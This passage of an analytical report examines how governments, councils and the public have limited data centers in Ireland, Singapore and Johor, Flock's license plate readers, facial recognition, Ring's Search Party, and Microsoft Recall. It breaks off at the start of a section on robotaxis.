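In November 2021 the CRU told the grid operators to offer a data center a connection only if doing so was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The CRU denied that this was a moratorium, saying one would be inappropriate and contrary to government policy. But the law firm William Fry wrote in *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* that the criteria were demanding enough to amount to a moratorium in practice.

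The CRU replaced this direction on December 12, 2025. Data centers can now connect only if they generate electricity and supply it to the wider market, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025). DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists the criteria for sites above 10 MVA, which is roughly 10 MW. They include generation at or near the site that can run on demand, new renewable generation equal to at least 80 percent of the site's annual consumption, and the site's location on the grid. A developer that waited out the halt was therefore delayed by up to four years and must now meet new terms to connect.

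Data centers continued to use a large share of Irish electricity after the halt. The 21 percent figure dates from two years after the direction, which restricted only new connections. A data center often uses much less power than it has secured, so its consumption can grow for years without a new connection. Malaysian data centers, for example, were consuming 603 MW in June 2025, 47 percent of their declared maximum, according to EdgeProp's *Data centres consume only about half declared power capacity*.

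The amount of capacity Ireland turned away is much harder to estimate. A developer that never gets a connection offer has no reason to announce where it built instead, and it could have chosen any of several European countries. The effect of Singapore's pause is easier to trace because so much of the demand went to one neighboring area.

### Singapore's pause and selective reopening

Singapore's government approved 14 data centers totaling 768 MW on state-owned industrial land in five years, up from 307 MW in the previous five. To slow this growth, it told the industry in 2019 that it would release no more state land for data centers and would pause their development on state land already in use, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021). Because the state controlled the land, the government could do this without a public vote or a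 dispute with a town council.

The government lifted the pause in 2022 but now chooses which projects to admit. Companies compete on energy efficiency and on what they would contribute to Singapore's international connections and wider economy. The first round awarded about 80 MW to four operators, according to the Economic Development Board's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre*. The next round drew more than 20 proposals, and in August 2026 four companies provisionally received 50 MW each, according to the board's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026). They must build on Jurong Island, an industrial island off the southwest coast, and use green energy for at least half of their power.

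Meanwhile, companies were building data centers in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Johor had 10 MW of capacity in 2021, according to the property firm JLL, while Singapore had about 1,000 MW, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022). The table's January 2025 figures are from DC Byte's *Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone* (2025), and its 2026 figures are from Foo's *Asia Pacific’s Data Centre Development Pipeline Reaches Record 26.5GW in H1 2026* (2026) and Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026).

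| Date | Johor, operating | Singapore, operating |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 MW | About 1,000 MW |
| January 2025 | 397 MW | 1,072 MW |
| First half of 2026 | 1,110 MW | More than 1,400 MW |

These sources don't all count capacity the same way, so the table shows the general trend better than the exact growth. According to *Malaysia's data centre capacity to double to 2,055MW by 2026* (Ong, 2026), JLL put completed capacity around Johor Bahru, the state capital, at only 850 MW in April 2026. Singapore's own growth presumably came mostly from data centers it had approved before the pause.

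### How much of Johor's growth came from Singapore

Jim and Azhar, writing for Reuters in July 2026, described Johor as the $35 billion beneficiary of Singapore's moratorium. Singapore's earlier approvals, 768 MW over five years or about 154 MW a year, allow a rough estimate of the capacity involved. At that rate, a three-year pause would have prevented about 460 MW of approvals. Over the seven years to August 2026, Singapore would have approved about 1,080 MW, but its two application rounds awarded only 280 MW, about 800 MW less. Even if all of that shortfall had gone to Johor, it would account for only about 70 percent of the capacity operating there.

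The shortfall could well be larger. Singapore's approvals had more than doubled from one five-year period to the next, and AI would probably have pushed demand up further. The ministry gave its five-year figure in February 2021, so the period may include part of the pause. But even without the pause, some of the missing data centers would not be running yet, and some companies might have gone elsewhere or built nothing.

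The displaced capacity did not move far, since Johor is close enough to Singapore for its data center operators to call in staff from there. Johor had almost nothing running two years after the pause began, and it took more than five years from that point to reach about 400 MW, close to the capacity Singapore may have lost to the pause. Once growth started, Johor reached that level in about three years. DC Byte's *SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025) describes one data center there that took eight months to build from prefabricated parts.

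Johor also had its own advantages. AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), from a research office that monitors Asian economies, lists cheap electricity, plentiful water, generous tax breaks and a low risk of earthquakes. Malaysia also appealed to American and Chinese companies as neutral ground. The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions* (2025) describes early investment from Chinese technology companies. Demand for generative AI surged only in late 2022, after Singapore had lifted its pause, and Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* lists that surge among the main reasons for investment in the region.

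Comparing Johor with the Klang Valley and Batam helps separate these causes. The Klang Valley, around Kuala Lumpur, has the same national tax breaks and a much longer history of data centers, but it is far from Singapore. It had 107 MW in 2024, about a quarter of Johor's capacity, so Malaysia's national advantages don't explain why so much of the growth was in Johor. The Indonesian island of Batam is also close to Singapore, yet it had only 8 MW in operation in July 2025, when Johor had 487 MW. Being near Singapore was evidently not enough either, and Johor also had Malaysia's power supply, ample land and government support.

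Some of Johor's capacity would probably never have been built in Singapore. DC Byte puts the typical Johor campus at 200 to 300 MW, while the winners of Singapore's latest round got 50 MW each. DC Byte expects Singapore to keep work that needs fast responses or tight control of data, and the training that uses the most power to move to neighboring countries. Singapore's limits may thus have led companies to a place where they could build larger campuses than Singapore would have allowed. The effect continues, and Fitch Ratings expects much of the demand that the 2026 round left unmet to move to Johor, according to Business Today's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026).

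### Limits and protests in Johor

Johor has since become more selective too. AMRO reports that the state rejected around 30 percent of the data center applications it received between June and October 2024, largely because the operators had not shown that they would use resources sustainably. In late 2025 Johor banned two categories of data center that use extremely large amounts of water.

In February 2026, residents protested in Iskandar Puteri, in the south of the state, against a 300 MW complex that the Chinese company ZDATA was building. According to Jim and Azhar, these were the first protests of their kind in Malaysia. Some residents complained that their water pressure had already dropped. ZDATA denied responsibility and told Reuters that its data center uses only treated wastewater. After complaints about dust, the land developer set up two free car washes. One resident had bought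 a house for the greenery and the hills behind it, and the builders had since leveled the land.

Water is now the tightest local limit on data centers. In October a federal minister warned that states sometimes approve data centers without considering the available water (Alhadjri, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*, 2026). Data centers in Johor had applied for 73 million liters of treated water a day, but the state approved only 21 million (Free Malaysia Today, *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres*, 2026). The approved amount serves 19 operating data centers and equals 1.05 percent of the state's treated water (Berita Harian, *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus*, 2026). The state denies that data centers caused its reservoirs to fall.

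AMRO's rule of thumb is that 100 MW of data centers with water-intensive cooling need about 4.2 million liters a day. At that rate, Johor's 1,110 MW would need about 47 million, but the state has approved less than half of that. Its data centers must be relying partly on recycled water or on cooling that uses less water, such as the air cooling Beale switched to in Tucson.

These limits have not stopped construction. Capacity being built in Johor nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 602 MW, according to Foo. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in February that Malaysia had for one to two years been limiting approvals for non-AI data centers, while AI projects kept priority, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens*.

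Some demand may already be moving again, this time from Malaysia to Thailand. An analyst at the property firm Savills told Reuters that inquiries about Thailand were increasing as Malaysia tightened its rules. In Bangkok, capacity under construction rose by 148 percent in the first half of 2026, to 859 MW, more than in Johor. That growth probably has other causes too, since data center construction was increasing across much of the region.

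## City decisions on license plate readers and facial recognition

City governments have more direct power over police technology than over data centers because they are usually the customer. They can let a camera contract expire, and the supplier has no vested right to renewal. In 2025 and 2026, hundreds of local governments used this power against Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that runs a national network of license plate readers.

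### How Flock's network works

Flock's cameras photograph the backs of passing cars. Software reads the plate and uses AI to identify details such as make, model and color, according to NPR's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*. Police can look up where a car has been, and the system flags cars listed as stolen. Until August 2026, Flock kept the records for 30 days by default.

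Each customer is supposed to control who else can search its records. Many share them widely, so a department with a few dozen cameras can search for cars that passed cameras in other cities and states. This sharing makes the network more useful to police, but many opponents object to it. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told NPR that a city's cameras can end up being used to enforce laws the city does not have.

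Flock says its customers own the data. But *Flock Safety has been a venture darling* (Gioino, 2026) reports that an inspector general in Los Angeles found one agreement that let Flock use certain material "for any purpose in Flock's sole discretion" and another that let it train machine learning systems on anonymized footage.

Flock installed its first cameras in 2017, mostly for homeowners' associations. By August 2026 it operated in more than 5,000 communities across 49 states, and its recurring revenue had passed $500 million a year.

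### The searches that alarmed councils

Immigration enforcement was the main concern in many early cancellations. According to the ACLU of Colorado, a civil liberties group, people in Denver learned that Flock had undisclosed partnerships with the Border Patrol and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Police elsewhere had also searched Denver's data for ICE. In Texas, deputies used Flock data to help investigate a woman they suspected of traveling for an abortion.

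Police officers also used the cameras for private purposes. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) cites a Washington Post count of nearly 50 cases in which officers were charged with or accused of misuse, many for tracking partners, former partners or relatives. These cases worried people who did not object to immigration enforcement, and by the summer of 2026 much of the opposition came from Republican areas.

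### Mountain View's audit

Mountain View, California, had 30 Flock cameras in a pilot program that began in 2024. In early 2026, its police department audited the system and found that Flock had turned on nationwide searching for one camera without the department's permission or knowledge. The city named the federal agencies that had gained access, including Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives offices in Kentucky and Tennessee. Flock had not kept records from that period, so it could not tell whether those searches had returned any of the city's data.

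The audit also found that a statewide search function had bypassed the city's controls on 29 of the 30 cameras. More than 250 California agencies had used it to make about 600,000 searches without Mountain View's permission, according to a summary by Berkeley's police oversight board (City of Berkeley (2026)). The number probably overstates the interest in Mountain View's drivers, since a statewide search covers many cities at once.

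Mountain View's police chief, Mike Canfield, shut off all 30 license plate cameras on February 2 and then recommended ending the contract. He still thought the cameras had helped solve crimes but no longer had confidence in "this particular vendor", according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Mountain View Council votes to get rid of license plate cameras* (2026). On February 24 the council voted unanimously to end the contract, and the city promised to remove the cameras as soon as possible.

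Dozens of residents had urged the council not to buy cameras from another company either, and it approved no replacement that night. But according to a meeting summary on Citizen Portal, staff would look into "query-only access" if the council later asked for it. That would presumably let Mountain View's police search other places' records without collecting their own.

### Denver's new supplier

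In May 2025, Denver's council voted 12–0 against extending the city's license plate reader contract with Flock, after Mayor Mike Johnston's administration had withdrawn its support. But the mayor kept the existing pilot running, according to Axios' *Denver's controversial license plate reader extension rejected* (2025), so the cameras stayed on.

In February 2026, Johnston announced that Denver would drop Flock and buy from Axon, which already supplied the city's body cameras and stored their footage. The council voted 7 to 6 on March 31 to approve a one-year, $150,000 contract, and Flock's cameras came down the same day (The Denver Gazette's *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon* (2026)). Part of the debate was whether to wait until the city's surveillance task force had helped write rules for the cameras.

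The change reduced surveillance. Denver kept plate readers but went from about 110 cameras to 50, and an official told CBS News that the new contract forbids selling the city's data or using it to train AI models. But Axon also has contracts with the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent agency. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told NPR that this made the choice puzzling. Langley had a commercial reason to say so, but his point is fair for a city that was worried about ICE.

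Other cities have made the same switch:

- Kenosha, Wisconsin, signed a long-term contract with Axon in January 2026. One alderman told FOX6's *Flock out, Axon in* that nobody had been caught misusing the cameras in Kenosha, but that the city wanted to get away from Flock's bad press.
- Reno, Nevada, approved an eight-year agreement with Axon for $21.8 million, which includes plate readers, by 5 votes to 2 in October (Heath, 2026, *Flock is out in Reno*).
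- Cleveland's mayor proposed replacing Flock with Axon in November, according to Lewis and Castele (2026), in *Cleveland looks to drop Flock, use Axon license plate readers*.
- Fresno, California, approved Axon cameras in early December despite residents' objections (Morano, 2026, *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*).

In these cities the campaign against Flock mainly helped a competitor. Reno may now find it harder to give up plate readers because it has made an eight-year commitment. But some councils have also rejected replacement cameras. Englewood, Colorado, rejected Axon's cameras when it canceled Flock's, and Albany, California, voted against Motorola's three days before its Flock contract expired.

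### How many governments have left

Several groups that oppose the cameras keep lists of cancellations, and they count different things.

The Institute for Justice (2026) uses the strictest definition, which excludes governments that only paused their cameras or switched suppliers. The institute is a law firm that is suing two cities over warrantless searches of plate reader data. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions, and its dates are approximate. DeFlock, a grassroots group, also counts rejected deals.

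| Count | What it includes | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeFlock, cited by NPR | Deactivated cameras, rejected deals and canceled contracts | To August 2026 | About 100 |
| Secure Justice, cited by TechSpot | Terminations, suspensions and non-renewals | 2021 to August 2026 | 214 |
| Institute for Justice | Cancellations and non-renewals, without pauses or switches | January 2025 to October 22, 2026 | 284 |

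The totals are rough. The Institute for Justice, for example, seems to list Newburgh, New York, twice. But the lists all show a sharp rise in cancellations. In February 2026, Michigan Public reported that at least 30 places had canceled or deactivated cameras since the start of 2025. Secure Justice recorded 90 in August alone, about four times as many as in July. By December the total was nearly 300 agencies, according to WSB-TV's *Flock lays off 391 employees* (2026).

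State governments influenced some of these local decisions. In late August, Governor Greg Abbott barred Texas state agencies from paying for Flock cameras, and Florida banned all plate readers from state highways, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*. Hewitt, Texas, then ended its contract because it had lost state funding, and Panama City, Florida, ended its contract because the state had ordered cameras off the right of way. In the data center disputes, by contrast, state governments have often overruled local refusals.

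A police chief or sheriff can often end the program without a council decision. In Martinsville, Virginia, the chief said the department could not "convince the public to trust the Flock system".

Even 284 governments are less than 6 percent of the 5,000 communities where Flock operates. In August, Langley told NPR that Flock would add seven times as many customers in 2026 as it lost, and told Gioino that the customer base was growing at ten times the rate of losses. But nearly 90 of the cancellations on the Institute for Justice's list came later, in September and the first three weeks of October.

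Flock reduced its staff through voluntary departures in October. On December 2 it cut another 391 jobs, about 28 percent of its workforce, after growing more slowly than it had expected, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). Primack's *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (2026) reported that the founders told employees the past year had been the company's most challenging. Flock was still growing, so the layoffs don't show that its network has shrunk, but they suggest that the backlash hurt the company more than Langley's comparison implied.

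### What Flock changed

On August 13, 2026, Flock announced several changes to its product, most of which turn optional safeguards into requirements by January 1, 2027. Rankin and Lauer describe the main ones:

- Every police customer must use an audit tool that looks for abnormal searches and locks out the user until someone has reviewed them.
- Officers must enter a code that ties each search to a case. They can override this in an emergency, but the system flags the override for review.
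- A customer can choose which types of offense outside agencies may search its data for, and so block immigration searches.
- The standard retention period falls from 30 days to seven, with longer storage for evidence in a case.

The audit tool can catch misuse, but only after the search has happened. Police in Savannah, Georgia, used the voluntary version to discover improper searches and fired six employees. The filter on offense types presumably works only if outside officers give the true reason for a search. The seven-day limit is only a default, and the Los Angeles police contract provides for five years.

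Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, called the changes "window dressing" because police would still decide whom to search for. Frommer wants searches to require a judge's warrant. The ACLU thought that shorter data retention could help but that the other measures repeated earlier ones that were inadequate. Flock's changes did not stop the cancellations, though some of the governments that left in September had probably started the process before the announcement.

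### The evidence on crime

Langley has estimated that Flock helps solve about a million crimes a year, according to Police1. Denver officials said plate readers helped recover hundreds of stolen vehicles and assisted in homicide investigations. Flock also helped police track the suspect in the 2025 shooting at Brown University.

These examples are good evidence that the cameras are of some use. But the million crimes presumably include many that police would have solved anyway, so the figure does not show how many would go unsolved without Flock. A better test would compare how the number of cases police solve changes in cities that remove their cameras and in similar cities that keep them. The 2026 cancellations may make such a study possible.

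Opponents mostly cite errors and abuse. According to The Record, the Los Angeles audit alleged that police had investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen. Such mistakes do real harm, but calculating an error rate would also require the number of correct alerts. Some governments found the cameras poor value. Rowan County, North Carolina, where residents had also fought a data center, dropped its contract because officials thought the money would be better spent elsewhere.

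### Bans on facial recognition

Bans on facial recognition are several years older than the decisions on license plate readers, so they better show whether local limits on police technology last. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first major American city to bar its police and other departments from using facial recognition. By early 2021, Oakland, Boston, Minneapolis and other cities had passed bans too. Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public.

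City bans on facial recognition cover the use of the technology rather than a contract with one company, so a city cannot avoid its own ban by changing suppliers. San Francisco, Boston and Portland were among the cities that still had bans in 2025. But in March 2024, San Francisco voters loosened the city's wider surveillance ordinance, allowing police to try new tools for up to a year before the city approves a policy for them.

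Other governments loosened their restrictions on facial recognition within two years, amid concern about violent crime. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020, then in July 2022 let police use it again to investigate violent crimes. Virginia barred local police from using it without the legislature's approval in 2021, and a year later replaced that rule with one that lets them use it under certain conditions.

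Police in cities with bans have also had other agencies run facial recognition searches for them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had requested at least five such searches since the city's ban, none of which produced a match, and that Austin officers had received results from at least 13. San Francisco's police department said its officers' requests were unauthorized. A department with its own system might run many more searches, so the bans probably prevented most of them, although these counts include only requests that left a record.

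New Orleans police got much more outside help. The Post reported in 2025 that a nonprofit, Project NOLA, was scanning faces with more than 200 cameras and sending alerts to officers' phones when it recognized someone on a watch list. The city's 2022 rules allowed searches for particular suspects but not continuous scanning of everyone on the street. The police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025, while reporters were investigating.

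City bans do not bind federal agents. In January 2026, The New York Times reported that ICE was using two facial recognition programs in Minnesota during its operation in Minneapolis. Minneapolis had barred its own police from using the technology almost five years earlier.

### What a city's refusal can limit

After a city removes its cameras, other places can still record its residents' cars when they drive through. When the city of Newburgh canceled its contract, for example, the neighboring town of Newburgh kept its cameras.

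Cancellations can still weaken the network for the customers who remain. Richmond, Virginia, decided not to renew its contract after July 2027, and its mayor said the tool was "less useful" now that other local governments had left. If many neighboring governments leave, each departure gives the others less reason to stay, which could reverse the effect that helped Flock grow. But cancellations account for under 6 percent of Flock's communities, so this has probably happened only in a few regions so far. With data centers, by contrast, a refusal in one county can make the next county more attractive to a developer.

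The cancellations have therefore limited local use much more than the technology itself. Police across most of the country can still search Flock's network, and Axon sells an alternative to cities that object mainly to Flock. El Paso, Texas, went further than most cities. It shut down its 150 cameras in September, and its council barred city officials from deploying any company's cameras again without council approval.

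## Features that Amazon and Microsoft withdrew or changed

A city that objects to a police camera can let the contract expire, but people who object to a feature in a doorbell camera or a laptop can only switch it off, buy another brand or complain. The company decides whether to change it. Microsoft backed down after such complaints in June 2024, and Amazon's home camera business, Ring, did so in February 2026.

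### How Search Party works

Ring launched Search Party in October 2025 to find lost dogs. When someone reports a missing dog in the Ring app, AI searches the recordings of outdoor Ring cameras in the area, according to Ring's *Keeping your community safe with Search Party*. If it finds a possible match, the camera's owner gets a picture of the missing dog along with the footage, and can share the footage or ignore the alert. The search ends after a few hours unless the dog's owner renews it. A related feature, Fire Watch, looks for smoke and flames when a wildfire is nearby.

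Ring turns Search Party on by default, and the feature scans recordings without asking permission each time, according to Consumer Reports' *Ring Privacy and Security Settings You Should Check Right Now*. Camera owners decide whether to share footage only after the scan. They can turn the feature off for any of their cameras, but people who walk past a camera have no equivalent setting.

Shortly before the Super Bowl, Ring let anyone in the United States use Search Party to look for a lost dog, even without a Ring camera. Amazon said the feature had helped bring home more than one dog a day. That is a tiny share of the million or more reports of lost or found pets in Ring's app the year before, though those reports also cover other animals.

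### The advertisement and the canceled partnership

Ring aired a 30-second advertisement during the Super Bowl on February 8, 2026. Nearly 125 million people watched the game, according to DW. The advertisement cost $8 million, according to *The Ring Super Bowl Ad*, the journalist David Pogue's interview with Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff. It showed cameras throughout a neighborhood searching for a lost dog. When one of them found the dog, a box labeled "Milo Match" appeared around it, according to 404 Media's *With Ring, American Consumers Built a Surveillance Dragnet*.

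Many viewers wondered whether Ring would use the same system to track people. The Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026) that some said on social media they would turn it off. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) pointed out that Ring already sold a face recognition feature, Familiar Faces, and could eventually combine it with neighborhood searches. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged Amazon to discontinue Familiar Faces. Holman (2026) wrote in *The New York Times* that Siminoff had been on an "apology tour" since the advertisement aired.

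Four days after the game, Ring canceled a project unrelated to Search Party, a partnership with Flock Safety that it had announced in October 2025. The partnership would have let police use Flock's software to ask Ring owners for footage through a Ring feature called Community Requests. It had not launched, so Flock never received any videos from Ring's customers.

Neither company gave the advertisement as a reason. Ring (2026) said the integration would take "significantly more time and resources than anticipated" and called the decision to cancel joint. Flock Safety's *Flock and Ring Cancel Announced Community Requests Integration* (2026) said only that the decision let both companies best serve their customers. Another Flock statement, reproduced in techyes' *Flock safety pausing partnership with ring* (2026), came closer to acknowledging outside pressure, saying that Flock had consulted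 customers, public officials and community groups and that the companies had canceled the plan "based on that engagement". Senator Markey's office (2026) cited the backlash and the senator's own years of oversight.

Cost may have been a real problem, but it was probably not a coincidence that Ring reached that conclusion in the same week as the backlash. The advertisement may not have been the main cause either, since Flock was already losing city contracts over immigration searches and Ring had reason to avoid the association. Perhaps Ring was already undecided, and the public reaction settled the decision.

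Fortune (2026) reported that the advertisement, which showed only Ring's technology, also made millions of people wary of Flock's network. *The “Search Party” Backfire* (Stromberg, 2026) describes a bipartisan debate about privacy that followed in Minnesota.

### What Ring kept

Ring kept Search Party, the feature that had angered viewers, and left it on by default. It also kept Community Requests, which, according to Ring, lets police departments that use Axon's evidence system post a request with the place, the time and an investigation code. Owners in the area receive a notification and can ignore it. After the shooting near Brown University in December 2025, seven people shared 168 videos in response to a request, and Ring says that one identified a key witness.

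The cancellation therefore ended plans to give police a second way to make requests. Axon kept its role in the system, so the change matters most to departments that use Flock but not Axon.

Soon after the cancellation, 404 Media's *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand ‘Search Party’ Surveillance Beyond Dogs* reported on an email Siminoff sent to employees in October 2025. In it, he described Search Party as "first for finding dogs" and imagined a future in which Ring could "zero out crime in neighborhoods". According to Android Authority, Ring replied that these remarks were about the technology's broad potential, and that Search Party is limited to lost pets and does not use human biometrics.

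The email is good evidence that Siminoff wanted to use the technology against crime, but it does not show that Ring planned to search for people. Three months before the advertisement, EFF had asked whether Ring could identify every camera that had detected a particular person's face if police compelled it to. Ring (2025) answered no, but it could presumably build the capability later.

Familiar Faces was also still active in August 2026 despite a lawsuit, according to Engadget's *Ring introduces better default encryption standards to address privacy concerns*. The lawsuit, a proposed class action, alleges that Ring collected visitors' facial data without their consent (Hale, 2026, *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent*). Visitors have few other options, because they are not Ring's customers and cannot change the camera's settings.

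### Encryption, a British launch and a flying camera

In August 2026, six months after the advertisement, Amazon announced Ring's most substantial privacy change, Throw Away the Key Encryption (TAKE). Ring began to introduce TAKE in September and plans to make it the default worldwide. TAKE encrypts videos with keys that change regularly. Ring keeps a copy of the keys in an isolated part of its cloud so that its AI features can process the videos, and deletes that copy after 24 hours. After that, only the customer's devices hold the keys, according to Gil (2026), in *Amazon's New Ring Security Cameras Can Fly Around Your House*.

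Ring says that if a customer uses TAKE, it can give police only non-video information, such as basic subscriber details, even when police have a warrant. If that is correct, TAKE limits police access more than the Flock cancellation did, because camera owners could always ignore a Community Request. Police can still seek the footage from the owner with a court order.

Ring has long offered end-to-end encryption, under which it never holds the keys, but turning it on disables person detection, face recognition and AI video search. TAKE does not limit Ring's own AI in the same way, because it lets cloud features run first and removes Ring's access afterward. It addresses the fear that Ring will hand stored videos to police, but not the objection to cameras that analyze everyone who passes.

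Meanwhile, Ring has continued to expand. In September it announced that Search Party for dogs would come to the United Kingdom in October (Wilmot, 2026, *Ring launches new feature that helps neighbours share local alerts*). In November it introduced a $250 drone that records video as it flies around inside a house, and a $1,000 wheeled robot that patrols businesses. The robot is due to ship on December 16 and the drone on January 27, although the drone still needs Federal Communications Commission approval.

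Guariglia and Budington (2026), in *Amazon Ring’s New Indoor Surveillance Drone Is Not Compatible with Privacy*, urged customers to think twice before buying the drone. Ring had first announced it in 2020. The six-year delay may not reflect public opposition, since Siminoff told Bloomberg that engineers had struggled to fit the cameras, sensors, batteries and propellers into something that could fly.

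### Recall's delay and redesign

Microsoft announced Recall in 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, a class of Windows computers with chips for running AI. Recall saves a screenshot every few seconds and lets users search the screenshots by describing what they remember seeing, such as "red barn."

Microsoft designed Recall to keep its data on the user's computer to protect privacy. But the first version stored screenshots and activity logs in unencrypted files, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft’s Recall feature raises new security concerns despite overhaul*. The security researcher Alexander Hagenah released a tool, TotalRecall, that could extract the data. In June 2024 Microsoft dropped its plan for a general release and limited Recall to members of its Windows Insider testing program.

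Microsoft then made four main changes:

- Recall stays off unless the user turns it on.
- It encrypts the stored data and protects it in an enclave, a part of the computer's memory isolated from other software.
- Users must confirm their identity with Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system, before they can see their snapshots.
- It tries to blur or leave out sensitive information such as credit card numbers and passwords.

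Owners of Copilot+ PCs began receiving the new version of Recall in April 2025, about ten months after the hold. That month, the University of Pennsylvania's information security office warned that Recall posed "substantial and unacceptable" security, legal and privacy problems and strongly urged the university's administrators to disable it, according to GeekWire (2026). A large customer that administers its own computers can thus refuse a feature for the whole institution.

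In 2026 Hagenah released a second tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, which copies Recall's pictures without breaking the encryption. After the user signs in, Recall has to pass the pictures to other software, and malicious software on the computer can copy them at that point without administrator rights. PC Gamer quoted Hagenah as saying that "the vault is real, but the trust boundary ends too early". Microsoft replied that the bypass is not a vulnerability, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*.

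This weakness is less serious than the original one, which let anyone who could read Recall's files see the screenshots. An attacker now has to get software running on the computer and wait for the user to sign in. But that software could then use Recall to get a searchable history of the user's earlier activity, whereas without Recall it could record only what happened after it started running. Users can avoid this risk by leaving Recall off.

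### Where Recall stands now

Recall is still available, but GeekWire reported in April 2026 that fewer than 10 percent of Windows 11 computers could run it. The low share mostly reflects Recall's hardware requirements, so it's a poor measure of what the criticism achieved.

The criticism seems to have affected Microsoft's plans. In January 2026, Zac Bowden reported in Windows Central that the company was rethinking Recall as part of a wider retreat from adding AI to Windows. In September, Slashdot's *Is Microsoft Quietly Killing Off Its 'Copilot+ PC' Brand?* (2026) cited another Windows Central article's argument that Recall's insecure debut had tarnished the brand of the computers built to run it.

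*Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) reports that by October Microsoft was testing Project Pantheon, an app that stores only what the user chooses to save and does not automatically record the screen. This would address the main privacy complaint more directly than encryption does, but it would give up much of Recall's purpose, which was to find things the user had not thought to save. TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* shows that some people disliked even a more limited tool.

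Microsoft may not have chosen between the two approaches. *Windows 11* (2026), a German news report from November, describes an apparent plan to change Recall further and then bring it to more users.

### Why the two companies gave up different things

| | Ring | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | The Flock integration, before it launched | The general release planned for 2024 |
| Redesigned | Encryption of stored videos | Default setting, storage, sign-in and filtering |
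| Kept | AI searches across a neighborhood's cameras, police requests through Axon, face recognition | Frequent snapshots of the screen that the user can search |

Hagenah had found a specific defect in Recall, and Microsoft could fix much of it and still sell the same feature. The complaint about Search Party was harder to address because viewers objected to the feature's purpose. Ring could have partly answered them by turning the feature off by default, but then fewer cameras would have taken part and Search Party would have found fewer dogs. Canceling the Flock integration was much easier because no customer was using it.

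The outcomes for these features can be classified in the same way as those for data centers. Microsoft delayed Recall and then released it with changes. The Flock integration was cancelled, though a close substitute was already in place. Amazon went ahead with Search Party as planned and later expanded it.

### National decisions and their reversal

When Ring canceled the Flock integration, the decision applied the same day to every Ring owner and police department in the country, including in places where nobody had complained. Tucson's refusal of Project Blue applied to only one site, and the developer found a way to build there without the city. A campaign that changes one company's decision can therefore achieve what hundreds of separate council votes might not.

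The company can also bring back a feature it withdrew, as Ring had already done. Ring's Request for Assistance tool made it easy for police to ask camera owners for footage, according to Consumer Reports' *Ring Ends Controversial 'Request for Assistance' Tool Used by the Police*. Civil liberties groups objected, and Ring retired the tool in 2024 under then chief executive Liz Hamren. Siminoff returned to run the company in April 2025 and restored its focus on fighting crime, according to TechSpot's *Ring reverses course, lets police request video footage again*. By September, police could request footage again through Community Requests, according to WBUR's *Ring says police partnerships help solve crimes* (2025).

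Ring announced that reversal publicly but did not have to hold a hearing or a vote. A council usually has to give notice and vote in public to undo a zoning decision, and opponents can sue if it skips a step. No comparable requirement would stop Ring from reviving the Flock integration, or Microsoft from turning Recall on by default in a later update.

Technical changes may last longer than canceled plans because outsiders can check some of them. Hagenah tested Microsoft's new protections and published the results within about a year of their release. Ring's assurance that it has no plan to search for people is harder for outsiders to test.

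Public attention is also hard to repeat. Search Party had been on by default for four months before the Super Bowl ad in February, and it had drawn some criticism, but far less than it did after the ad. A company restoring an unpopular feature would be unlikely to advertise it so widely.

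## Resistance to robotaxis and automated ports

People who object to driverless taxis still have to share the street with them, whereas a laptop owner can leave Recall off. Opponents of these robotaxis worry about street safety and about people who drive for a living. Dockworkers also fear for their jobs as terminals automate. The drivers have relied mainly on state law, while the dockworkers have a contract they won by striking.

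### San Francisco's objections

In California, a robotaxi company needs permits from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. Cities do not issue robotaxi permits. San Francisco could argue its case before the CPUC but had no vote on the commission's decision.

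In 2023 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Cruise, which belonged mostly to General Motors, asked to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's transportation agencies and fire department objected. Driverless cars had stopped in traffic, held up buses and gotten in firefighters' way, and the fire department had recorded more than 50 incidents that year. The city wanted the companies to expand in stages and report more data, but it did not ask for a ban. On August 10 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved both requests 3 to 1.

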